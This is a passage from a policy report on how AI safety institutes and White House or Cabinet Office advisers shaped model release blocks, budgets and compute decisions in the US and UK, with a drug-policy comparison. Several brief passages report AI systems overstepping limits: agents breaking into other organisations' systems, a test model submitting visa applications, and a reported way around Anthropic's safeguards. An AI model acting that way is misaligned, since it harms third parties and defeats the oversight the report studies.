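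The Commerce Department held the legal authority. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Lutnick relied on two grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

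Both grounds were open to challenge. Customers normally use a model over the internet while it stays on the company's servers, and export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology, but a Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and mentioned no particular answers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented. Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, so the courts had little time to settle the matter.

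Reporters who saw the letter disagreed about its reasons. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) gives fear of Chinese or Russian military use as Lutnick's motive. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times) says he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both may be right, because the regulation requires a risk of military use, and Lutnick could have cited that risk to meet the legal test without offering evidence for it.

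A more specific event probably prompted the letter. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, writes that an American company had warned senior officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Anthropic said the method had uncovered only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). Officials from Commerce and other parts of the government did weigh in, according to a Politico report that Transformer relays. They included Cairncross, Lutnick, Kessler, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several White House aides. They could have talked at length without holding a formal review.

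CAISI took part mainly as a source of technical advice. Transformer says CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do. Fall then met Anthropic and other officials on the Monday after the block. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its launch. If that is right, Lutnick overrode the government's approval within three days of the launch. But the source sided with the company, and Reuters did not name the agency that approved the model.

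It is much harder to establish who prevailed. Transformer describes a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, business leaders and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Lutnick appears to have had less influence than the others, although he signed the letter. The article does not identify who first wanted the block, but it reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

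On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a Commerce review of the security concerns.

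This result fits what Bessent and Wiles reportedly wanted. But Anthropic's engineers had met officials almost daily, and might have satisfied Commerce without help from the White House.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was shorter and less public. Transformer says the administration delayed the model and then approved it, with CAISI only peripherally involved. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed developer that previewed new models to the government and released them on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners. The date and circumstances fit GPT-5.6, but the identification is an inference.

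The developer said it had limited the release at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. It called this a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks. Neither account mentions a legal order, and officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. The government's "approval" was therefore probably an informal agreement that the company could go ahead. The company did not have to wait for it, but Lutnick had shown two weeks earlier that he might act against a developer whose model worried him.

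The company itself linked the limited release to a government request, so its statement is better evidence of influence than most of the British examples. The statement does not show how long the request delayed the release, because the company may have planned a gradual launch anyway. The company also did not disclose which officials made the request or whether anyone in government opposed it.

| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
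|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Commerce, under an untested reading of export law | None reported; the company agreed to a request |
| Consulted | White House, Treasury and Commerce officials; CAISI gave technical advice | "The government"; CAISI was peripheral |
| Who prevailed | Lutnick imposed the block; Bessent and Wiles reportedly pressed for its end | Unknown |
| Quality of the evidence | Good for the letters and for Kessler's testimony; weak for private influence | A company statement for the request; one outlet for CAISI's role |

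CAISI was in the same department as the officials who could block a model, yet its tests seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer also found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's two models listed several vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI had discovered but none that CAISI had. This may understate CAISI's work, since officials had just told it to stop publishing. The year before, OpenAI had credited both institutes with helping to fix its safeguards.

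### ONCD's influence and its limits

Cairncross, the national cyber director, had more influence than CAISI over model testing but hardly any more legal power. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* explains that the director advises the president, coordinates agencies and comments on their budgets. The director cannot order another department to act. Congress created the post, but any real authority has to come from the president.

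Cairncross still got CAISI to stop publishing, helped negotiate with Anthropic and carried out much of the June order. His office also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. Lutnick's invitation to help run CAISI may explain some of this, but not why the two companies took the request seriously. They probably assumed that Cairncross was acting for the president.

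That kind of influence can end quickly. In November 2026, Trump replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. According to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, the change was one of the first tasks of Stephen Miller, the new White House chief of staff. A person familiar with the change said Cairncross had lacked the right credentials. The White House was also facing criticism over outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies caused by patches for flaws that AI had found.

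MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026) reported that the White House announced on 25 November that it would put its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. Only Congress can abolish the Office of the National Cyber Director, but the president can reassign its work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though weak, had kept its basic job through a change of president.

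### Sacks and Clayton

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's first AI czar. He had no department, so he depended on persuading Trump and other officials. His access to Trump evidently did not depend on the job. The clearest sign of his influence, the cancelled signing of 21 May, came after he had left it.

Sacks's success was also limited. He had warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment, and he may have weakened the order, but Trump still signed a narrower one 12 days later. The Journal described it as a win for Cairncross and Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in testing.

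Someone who wants the government to do less is well suited to a job without a department. Sacks needed no staff to persuade the president not to sign a document. An adviser who wanted the government to test every frontier model would need engineers, secure computers and the cooperation of several agencies, and access to the president does not provide any of these by itself.

Jay Clayton has more of these resources. A corporate lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, he became director of national intelligence on 3 August 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Trump made him AI czar two months later, and he kept the intelligence job. As director, he advises the president on intelligence, coordinates the intelligence agencies and oversees their main budget programme. He can ask those agencies whether a foreign government has stolen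 a model.

Holding both jobs could also bias Clayton's judgement. The Washington Post reported that intelligence agencies wanted a larger role in evaluating models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. He may have to settle a dispute between CAISI and the intelligence agencies he oversees.

His intelligence post gives him no authority over releases, either. Executive Order 14409 makes the NSA's director responsible for classifying models and does not mention the director of national intelligence. The Commerce Department administers the export controls.

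Sacks and Clayton are hard to compare fairly because Sacks worked mostly before agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, while Clayton took over after those incidents had alarmed both parties. Trump might have listened to a security official in October 2026 regardless of what other post that official held.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and named Clayton to lead it. Under an order Trump signed on 29 September, "super intelligence" is the administration's official term for artificial intelligence. CAISI changed its name again to match, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

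Clayton chairs the Force, and its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. None of the four comes from Commerce. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as members and Sacks as an outside participant. The Force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, who was Wiles in October and is presumably Miller now.

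The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this period began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. The deadline is therefore about 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

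Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The charter reportedly also covers whether the law should require companies to report such incidents, as the EU's AI Act already does for serious ones.

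Democrats doubted the Force would achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it was a public-relations exercise. But some members of the Force have legal powers of their own. Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and he might use that power against a developer that misled the public about safety.

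Other departments have begun to organise around the Force. The Justice Department set up its own task force, partly to serve as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an investigation involving AI. This could keep agencies from working against each other, and would also give senior officials an early chance to discourage a case against a favoured company.

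The most concrete result so far came on 3 December, when members of the Force met the companies that had signed the White House accord of 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal monitoring teams by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

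The accord already provided for auditors and board committees, so the Force's main contribution seems to have been setting public deadlines. These could still matter, because a company that misses one has to explain why. But the accord is voluntary, and by early December no report had linked the Force to a delayed launch or a repaired safeguard.

### CAISI's informal line to the White House

The two former officials who told the Associated Press about CAISI's informal reporting line spoke anonymously and did not name the White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

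In October, The Information had cited a White House official as saying that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The two accounts probably describe the same arrangement. If so, one of the two supervisors lost his job within weeks.

The White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. The events of June support that argument. CAISI had tested Anthropic's model, but the officials who argued about it seem to have paid little attention to the results. Testers who worked in the same building as those officials might at least have corrected technical mistakes while the decision was still open.

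Security is another argument for central control. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a bank's network could help criminals do the same before the bank fixes the flaw. The NSA can compare a model's abilities with classified information about what foreign hackers already do, which civilian testers may not be allowed to see. When several agencies each hold some of this information, someone has to decide who can see which parts.

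Critics of the arrangement fear political interference. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps to set the standard for a covered model and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch an error. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a tempting target for thieves.

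Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a weaker reason to stop publishing assessments altogether, because CAISI could report that a model had passed a danger threshold without explaining how. AISI published the results of its Zero Energy test from the centre of the British government, so testers close to the head of government can still publish. Distance from the president did not protect CAISI's freedom to publish, which it lost while it was still two levels down in a department.

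Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth may conflict with safety. The White House could instruct testers in any of those departments too. The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding outside checks instead. Federally funded research centres that take no money from developers would assess the models, and government agencies would still make the final decision. That would take time and money, but the centres already have secure buildings and staff who can handle classified work.

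The informal reporting line may also make it harder to find out who influenced a test result. ONCD is exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests, and the separation of powers limits how far Congress can question presidential advisers, as Lawfare explains. Commerce is an ordinary department, so Congress can summon its secretary and journalists can request its records. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and if they ask why CAISI's reports stopped, they may find it harder to question the officials who gave the instruction than the people who followed it.

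## Who decides on funding and computing power

A budget is better evidence of an office's influence than an organisation chart, because money for one office usually comes at the expense of another. Decisions on supercomputers and chip exports are also useful evidence because they leave a record of who made them.

### How a safety office gets its money

A British safety office gets its money through its host department. At a spending review, the Treasury negotiates a settlement with each secretary of state, which sets what the department may spend over several years. The secretary of state then divides the money among the department's offices. Parliament votes on the totals every year and almost never changes them. A large project such as a supercomputer also needs separate Treasury approval, even when the settlement is large enough to cover it.

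When an office moves between departments, its existing budget normally moves with it, so AISI did not have to secure its funding again when it joined the Cabinet Office. At the next spending review, however, Cabinet Office ministers will have to argue for its funding. Their budget is much smaller than the science department's, so they will find it harder to cover a shortfall from elsewhere.

More people have to approve CAISI's funding. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the steps. NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which sends its own to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. The president then submits a budget to Congress, where the House and Senate write separate bills and reconcile them. After the president signs the final bill, the executive branch reviews NIST's spending plan. OMB releases the money in portions,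 and Commerce allots NIST its share.

Congress can also attach instructions to funding. For the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, it told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement. According to Federal Budget IQ, "up to" $10 million of this was for CAISI. Because that figure was a maximum, NIST could have given the centre less.

The same law barred agencies from shifting funds to relocate offices or employees without congressional approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. This restriction may be one reason CAISI's staff began reporting informally to the White House while the centre stayed in Commerce, though no official has given that explanation.

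### What AISI and CAISI have received

The table converts currencies at $1.33 to the pound. British financial years run from April to March, and American ones from October to September. A dash marks a year without a reliable figure.

| Office and year | Money | Staff | Host department's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and its taskforce, 2023/24 | £100m ($133m) to start up, rather than a yearly budget | About 30 technical staff by May 2024 | — |
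| AISI, 2024/25 | — | — | — |
| AISI, 2025/26 | About £66m ($88m) | More than 100 technical staff | DSIT: about £15bn ($20bn) |
| CAISI, 2024 | $10m (£7.5m) | — | — |
| CAISI, 2025 | $10m (£7.5m) | — | Commerce: $10.4bn (£7.8bn) |
| CAISI, 2026 | $10m, plus about $5m from a loan (£11m in all) | Less than a third of AISI's | Commerce: $11.1bn (£8.4bn) |
| CAISI, 2027 | $28m (£21m) requested | — | Commerce: $9.2bn (£6.9bn) requested |

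The American figures are firmer than the British ones. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts CAISI's funding at $10 million for each of the three years to 2026. NIST's starting figure for CAISI is slightly higher, at $11 million. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money to improve their systems, and Transformer reports that CAISI is spreading its $10 million over two years.

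Published comparisons with Britain vary depending on whether they count the loan. The Associated Press put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer, which counted the loan, put it at almost six times. Both figures are consistent with an AISI budget of between £60 million and £70 million.

AISI also received a larger share of its department's budget, about 0.4% of DSIT's in 2025/26, while CAISI's appropriation was about 0.1% of Commerce's. Commerce also pays for the census, the weather service and much else, so the shares are only a rough guide to what ministers thought of each office.

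### Why AISI got more

AISI was already far ahead of CAISI while it belonged to a line department, so its move to the Cabinet Office cannot explain the gap, but its earlier position might. The taskforce that became AISI received its £100 million when its chair reported to Rishi Sunak. Afterwards AISI answered to a department devoted entirely to science and technology. CAISI has to compete with NIST's laboratories before its request reaches the commerce secretary.

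Timing also hurt the American centre. The two institutes began in the same month, but NIST's total funding fell from $1,627 million in 2023 to $1,157 million in 2025, according to NIST. Much of the fall was in projects that members of Congress had requested for their own areas, which would not have paid for AI testing anyway. Still, a new office is harder to establish when its parent agency is looking for savings.

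CAISI's funding changed less than presidents' budget requests did. In March 2024 the Biden administration asked for $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI research, testing and standards (NIST, 2024). That request covered NIST's AI work generally, and CAISI received $10 million, the same as the year before. The Trump administration's first full request listed no increases for any part of NIST (NIST, 2025), but Congress again provided up to $10 million for CAISI.

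Trump's next budget would instead raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST as a whole to $854 million. That is more than a quarter below NIST's 2026 level, even when the projects requested by members of Congress are excluded. Gates and Szakal tie the CAISI increase to the president's AI Action Plan of July 2025, so the plan to expand CAISI may predate the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026. Members of the House had also asked for more money in April, in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

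CAISI's placement did not change, so it cannot explain why the administration requested no extra money one year and an extra $17 million the next. The president's support seems the more likely cause, but that support has not yet produced any money. When the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its spending bills on 12 November, six weeks into the 2027 fiscal year, the House and Senate still had to agree on a total for NIST.

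A British prime minister with a majority can count on Parliament to approve spending, so Sunak could commit £100 million with confidence, while Biden and Trump both depended on Congress. A leader's backing combined with control over the budget probably best explains the gap. AISI's extra £120 million in the autumn 2026 Budget fits this explanation, but it also came after the move to the centre, so it does not show whether the increase resulted from the move or from the leader's backing and budget control.

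Legal power may help explain why two offices under the same Commerce secretary have very different budgets. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, received $235 million in 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, more than 20 times CAISI's appropriation. The Senate's bill in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would raise this to $414.2 million. BIS needs licensing officers and enforcement agents because the law makes it responsible for issuing licences and enforcing rules, and it can cite that workload when it asks for money. Congress can keep CAISI's budget small without leaving any legal duty unmet.

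### H.R. 9363

CAISI still lacks a statute that defines its work. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill on 18 June that would provide one, H.R. 9363. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), lists three Republicans and one Democrat as original co-sponsors.

The bill would keep the centre in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A president could no longer abolish it without Congress. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would also give the centre's director a place in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convenes. The director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office.

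These rights would improve on CAISI's informal access, but they might not have helped it in June 2026, when Commerce blocked Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without a formal interagency review. If senior officials decide something in calls and private meetings, they can say there is no process for the director to join.

The bill would also give the director no regulatory or enforcement authority, and testing agreements would stay voluntary. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no protection against dismissal, so the White House could still arrange a removal like that of Collin Burns. The director could publish assessments but would not have to.

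The confidentiality clause might reduce CAISI's influence over releases. It would bar any government from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gave CAISI. Developers would have less reason to fear sharing a model, but if CAISI found a dangerous flaw in one, Commerce might be unable to rely on the developer's information when considering restrictions.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The figure is $8 million below what Trump requested for 2027. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a rule that stops a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by House appropriators. The centre's legal basis would expire five years after enactment, probably before the sixth year of funding ends.

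Obernolte wanted far more. An earlier draft bill he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop. He told a hearing in July that CAISI needed "closer to $100 million a year", or about £75 million, slightly more than AISI received in 2025/26. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that the centre could use more resources, partly because it competes with private companies for experts, but he did not endorse a figure.

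Accounts differ on how the larger sum failed. Transformer reports that the ceiling stopped amendments before members introduced them. The House Science Committee lists an Obernolte amendment for $100 million as withdrawn, and FedScoop reports that he withdrew it because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. These explanations could both be true. Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported going above $20 million.

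Members nevertheless gave the centre more work by adopting amendments on standards for AI agents, on research into how models reach their answers, and on assessing AI that does AI research by itself. Obernolte withdrew a separate proposal to let the centre hire as many technical experts as it needed, so the bill kept its limit of 15 appointments on special pay terms.

The committee approved the bill 29–0. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it had not reached the House floor by 17 September and that Obernolte said it could join a larger package for a vote in December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed both chambers by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it under a Democratic majority, which might be at least as friendly to CAISI but could want different terms.

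### British supercomputers

In 2023, Sunak's government promised an £800 million supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh that could do a billion billion calculations a second. It also promised another £500 million for the AI Research Resource, the set of public machines on which AISI had priority.

Labour shelved both in August 2024, a month after it took office. DSIT said the previous government had announced the £1.3 billion without budgeting for it, a claim Conservatives disputed. The university had already spent £31 million on a building. DSIT announced the decision after the Treasury reviewed unfunded commitments across government, so the two departments probably made it jointly.

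AISI had an interest in the outcome. Its priority access let it use the machines ahead of others, but did not affect how many the government bought. No public account describes the institute as taking part in the decision, and any private objections it made did not prevent the cut.

A week before the shelving became public, the government had asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to write a plan for AI. His *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, recommended expanding the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Keir Starmer accepted the plan and made Clifford his adviser on AI opportunities. In June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, revived the Edinburgh supercomputer project with up to £750 million in funding.

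Clifford probably had some influence on this reversal. He proposed a specific target to the prime minister, and the Treasury later funded more computing. But Reeves might have restored the machine without him, because she had changed her borrowing rules in October 2024 to allow more public investment, and the university and Scottish politicians had spent months arguing for the machine.

AISI did benefit from the machines that were not cancelled. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025, gave the research resource more than 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and AISI could use it for tests and safety research. However, this fulfilled a promise ministers made in 2023, and AISI did not choose the machine's site, size or other users.

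### The Sovereign AI Unit and the break-up of DSIT

Clifford's plan also called for a body to help British AI companies grow. Ministers created the Sovereign AI Unit inside DSIT and gave it up to £500 million. The unit, chaired by the venture capitalist James Wise, can invest in companies and give them access to computing power. It has more direct say than AISI over who gets public resources, because it can choose among applicants within limits that ministers and the Treasury set.

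Verdict notes that DSIT had led work on computing infrastructure and AI Growth Zones under the plan. The UK government's fact sheet on the department's break-up in July 2026 did not mention public supercomputers or the Sovereign AI Unit.

| Responsibility | Before July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AISI and its access to public computing | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| National AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
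| Public supercomputers | DSIT, through research funders | Probably BIST, which took over research funding |
| Sovereign AI Unit | DSIT | Unclear; BIST has the links to public investment banks, while the Cabinet Office has AI strategy |

If this reading is right, AISI now belongs to a different department from the one that pays for its supercomputers. Under DSIT, one secretary of state could settle a dispute over chips between AISI's testers and university researchers, but now two departments might have to agree. Kanishka Narayan's joint post could help, although the published arrangements do not give him the final say in either department.

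### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department owns some of the world's largest supercomputers. In November 2025 Trump ordered it to join them with federal scientific data and AI models in a programme called the Genesis Mission, which he hoped would speed up research in fields such as energy and materials.

Trump divided the authority between the Energy Department and the White House, with no named role for CAISI. The energy secretary would build and run the system. Kratsios would provide "general leadership" and coordinate the other agencies. The department would also work with David Sacks, then the AI czar, on partnerships with outside companies.

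Kratsios therefore had a formal role in directing computing resources, which is more than most coordinators get. The department still had the machines, staff and contracts. He could issue guidance and appeal to the president if he wanted its laboratories to prioritize a problem, but he could not order chips himself.

The order did not provide new money. According to MeriTalk, Trump proposed $53.9 billion for the department for 2027, about 10% more than before, and wanted to redirect clean-energy funds to AI. A newsletter, *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*, describes a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum and $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories. That is more than 40 times the sum requested for CAISI. Congress will decide whether to fund them. The House Science Committee has also approved a bill to establish a national computing resource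 for academic researchers, by 29–0, the same margin as the CAISI bill.

### Licences to sell chips to China

An American company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to China needs a licence from BIS. The Defense, State and Energy departments can review the application. If they disagree, the case can go up through a series of committees to the president. Neither CAISI nor the AI czar has a formal role in this procedure.

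President Trump made the most important recent decisions himself. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, which in effect stopped sales. It reversed course in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. BIS changed its rules the next month to judge such applications case by case.

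Sacks argued publicly for selling American chips abroad. He feared a ban would leave the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. Opponents thought computing power was China's main weakness in AI and that sales would help its developers and army catch up. Press reports described Sacks as an important ally of Huang inside the White House.

Sacks's influence is hard to separate from Trump's own wishes. Trump liked the revenue and was negotiating a wider trade deal with Xi Jinping. Huang could also make his case to the president in person. Sacks may have made the decision easier to defend without changing it.

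CAISI could have contributed technical evidence on whether to sell better chips, such as an estimate of how far Chinese models trailed American ones. Congress told NIST to evaluate Chinese AI capabilities, and the centre had tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. But no report links CAISI's findings to a licensing decision. The new BIS rule also required private laboratories to test the chips independently before export.

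### How often these offices took part

| Decision | Who decided | Safety office | AI adviser or coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving British supercomputers, 2024 | DSIT and Treasury ministers | No reported part | No reported part |
| Restoring and expanding them, 2025 | Starmer and Reeves | No reported part | Clifford recommended expansion |
| Funding the Sovereign AI Unit, 2025 | Treasury and DSIT ministers | No reported part | Clifford recommended such a body |
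| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Trump, then the Energy Department | No named role | Kratsios had formal leadership; Sacks had a smaller formal part |
| H200 sales to China, 2025–26 | Trump, then BIS | No reported part | Sacks argued for sales |

The safety offices decided none of these five cases and had no reported part in any of them. The advisers and coordinators made recommendations or argued for a position in three and helped direct one. AISI and CAISI apply for their own budgets, and others decide how much they get.

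Five prominent decisions are a small sample, and officials may have asked AISI's engineers for advice on hardware without recording it. Unsurprisingly, offices set up to test models also do not choose supercomputer sites. Their absence from the chip decisions is more notable, because more computing power could let Chinese developers train models with the dangerous abilities that CAISI tests for.

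The coordinators' record gives some support to the access argument, since Clifford, Sacks and Kratsios all worked close to a head of government. But each of them wanted more computing or more sales, as did the leader he advised, so their cases do not show whether an adviser at the centre could persuade a reluctant leader to restrict computing power. The three British decisions do not show what AISI could achieve from the Cabinet Office either, because it was still in DSIT when ministers made them.

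## Central units in other policy fields

The AI units beside heads of government are too new to show how such units fare over many years or after their patrons leave. Three units in other fields have longer records. The US Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) has reviewed federal drug spending since the late 1980s. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) could block many government technology projects in the 2010s, and its Vaccine Taskforce arranged the purchase of the country's Covid-19 vaccines. Each unit had a powerful patron at the centre of government, but they controlled money in very different ways.

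### How the drug czar certifies a budget

Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy in 1988 and put it in the Executive Office of the President. Its director, often called the drug czar, coordinates the police, border, military and health agencies that work on drugs but runs none of them. The office's main formal power is over their budgets. The U.S. Code's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* still requires it to "assess and certify the adequacy" of federal drug programmes and their funding.

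The General Accounting Office's *Drug Control* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, traces the procedure for the fiscal 1999 budget. Agencies had to send their drug budgets to ONDCP at the same time as to their own superiors, and before sending them to OMB, the president's budget office. ONDCP's analysts then judged whether the money was enough to carry out the national drug strategy. ONDCP's internal memos described this judgement as a collective opinion, not a technical analysis.

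In the summer, ONDCP wrote to departments about programmes that needed more money, and its director met cabinet secretaries to argue for them. Departments submitted their final requests in the autumn, and the director either certified or refused each one. When refusing, the director had to name the programme or sum that would make the budget adequate. The law required the department to comply before it submitted its budget to OMB.

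A department could ignore ONDCP's refusal to certify its budget and take its case to OMB and the president, who settled the figure that went to Congress, so the refusal was not a veto. ONDCP also had no money of its own to offer. That year it certified the budgets of 13 departments and agencies and refused one, the Pentagon's.

### The 1997 dispute with the Pentagon

In September 1997 the Pentagon showed the director, a retired general named Barry McCaffrey, a draft budget with $809 million for drug control in 1999, down from $848 million for 1998. He asked the defence secretary, William Cohen, to add $141 million: $75 million to reduce coca growing in the Andes, $30 million for the National Guard's drug work, $24 million for operations with Mexico and $12 million for the Caribbean. The newsletter article *Drug Czar "Sends a Message" to the Pentagon Over Anti-Drug Budget* (1997) put the existing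 Andean budget at $75 million, so McCaffrey wanted to double it.

Cohen replied that the sums were excessive. The Pentagon already planned to spend $12 million in Mexico and would find it hard to spend more. It also needed new legal authority from Congress to expand its work in the Andes. On 6 November McCaffrey refused to certify the budget, a step that the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon's Effort in Fight* called unprecedented. He wrote to senior officials and members of Congress the next day, then appealed to OMB and the president.

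| Stage | Pentagon's drug budget |
|---|---|
| Enacted for 1998 | $848m |
| Pentagon's draft for 1999 | $809m |
| McCaffrey's demand | $950m |
| President's budget for 1999 | $883m |
| Enacted for 1999 | $937m |

In late December the Pentagon agreed with OMB on $883 million. The increase of $74 million was just over half of what McCaffrey had asked for. The Pentagon also promised to redirect $15 million of expected savings to the National Guard's programme.

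McCaffrey probably deserves credit for only some of this increase. The Pentagon had told him in September that it might add money once it had settled its overall budget with OMB. The concession was also small for a department that spent more than $250 billion a year. He has even less claim to the money Congress added later, because most of it came from an emergency spending package that Congress passed together with a drug control act he and the administration had opposed as micromanagement.

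ONDCP did worse with other agencies. In October 1997 it drafted a letter refusing to certify the budget of the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, which funds drug treatment. In response, the agency's parent department raised the agency's drug request from $1,438 million to $1,630 million, an increase that officials there called unusual. OMB then cut the figure to $1,360 million, below the original request. ONDCP also asked OMB for $160 million more for the Customs Service, but OMB cut the service's request by $100 million. Across the government, ONDCP appealed for $719 million in extra spending. The president allowed $100 million and let ONDCP recommend how to divide it.

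OMB is also in the Executive Office, so McCaffrey's closeness to the president gave him no advantage over it. He could get a cabinet secretary to change a budget request, but OMB controlled the total. An AI coordinator in the White House or the Cabinet Office would presumably face the same problem with OMB or the Treasury.

The legal basis of the certification power was also weaker in 1997 than it looked. The statute had lapsed on 30 September, five weeks before McCaffrey's refusal, and Congress did not renew it until October 1998. Congress had kept funding the office, and an executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code repeated part of the procedure. Departments still had a better excuse than usual to ignore ONDCP, but nearly all took part. They may have cared more about what the president would think than about whether the statute was in force.

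ONDCP had stronger powers that it hardly used. By 1999 it had never used its power to issue a notice directing how an agency spent its drug money, or its power to move money between agencies that agreed to it. Its officials told the auditors that transfers could damage their working relationships. The auditors thought the power to issue notices made ONDCP's requests more persuasive, which is plausible but hard to check.

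ONDCP outlasted its political backers, but its resources depended on them. President Bill Clinton cut its staff from 146 to 25 in 1993, then rebuilt it when he appointed McCaffrey in 1996, although it stayed in the Executive Office throughout. Clinton and McCaffrey left office in January 2001, and the director later lost the cabinet seat McCaffrey had held. Sacco and Finklea (2021), in *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role*, noted that the post was outside the president's cabinet. The office was still important enough in January 2026 for the Senate to vote on a new director, Sara Carter, whom it confirmed 52 to 48, according to RTTNews' *Senate Confirms Sara Carter As US Drug Czar* (2026).

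### The Government Digital Service's spending controls

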